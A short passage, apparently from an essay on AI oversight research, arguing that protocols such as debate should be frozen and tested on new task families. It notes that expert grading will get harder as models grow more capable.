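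Freezing a protocol for a test doesn't have to stop development, because a team can test a frozen copy while it works on the next version. Testing the next version will require new task families. The objection that protocols are too immature to freeze is also weaker for debate, which dates from 2018 and which researchers already use to train models. Anyone who still considers a protocol too immature can keep improving it, but should claim only that it works on the tasks used to develop it.

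Waiting will make these tests harder to run, because experts will be able to mark answers in fewer subjects as models become more capable. Proof-checking software can do some of the marking in mathematics, but nothing comparable exists for most questions in law or medicine.
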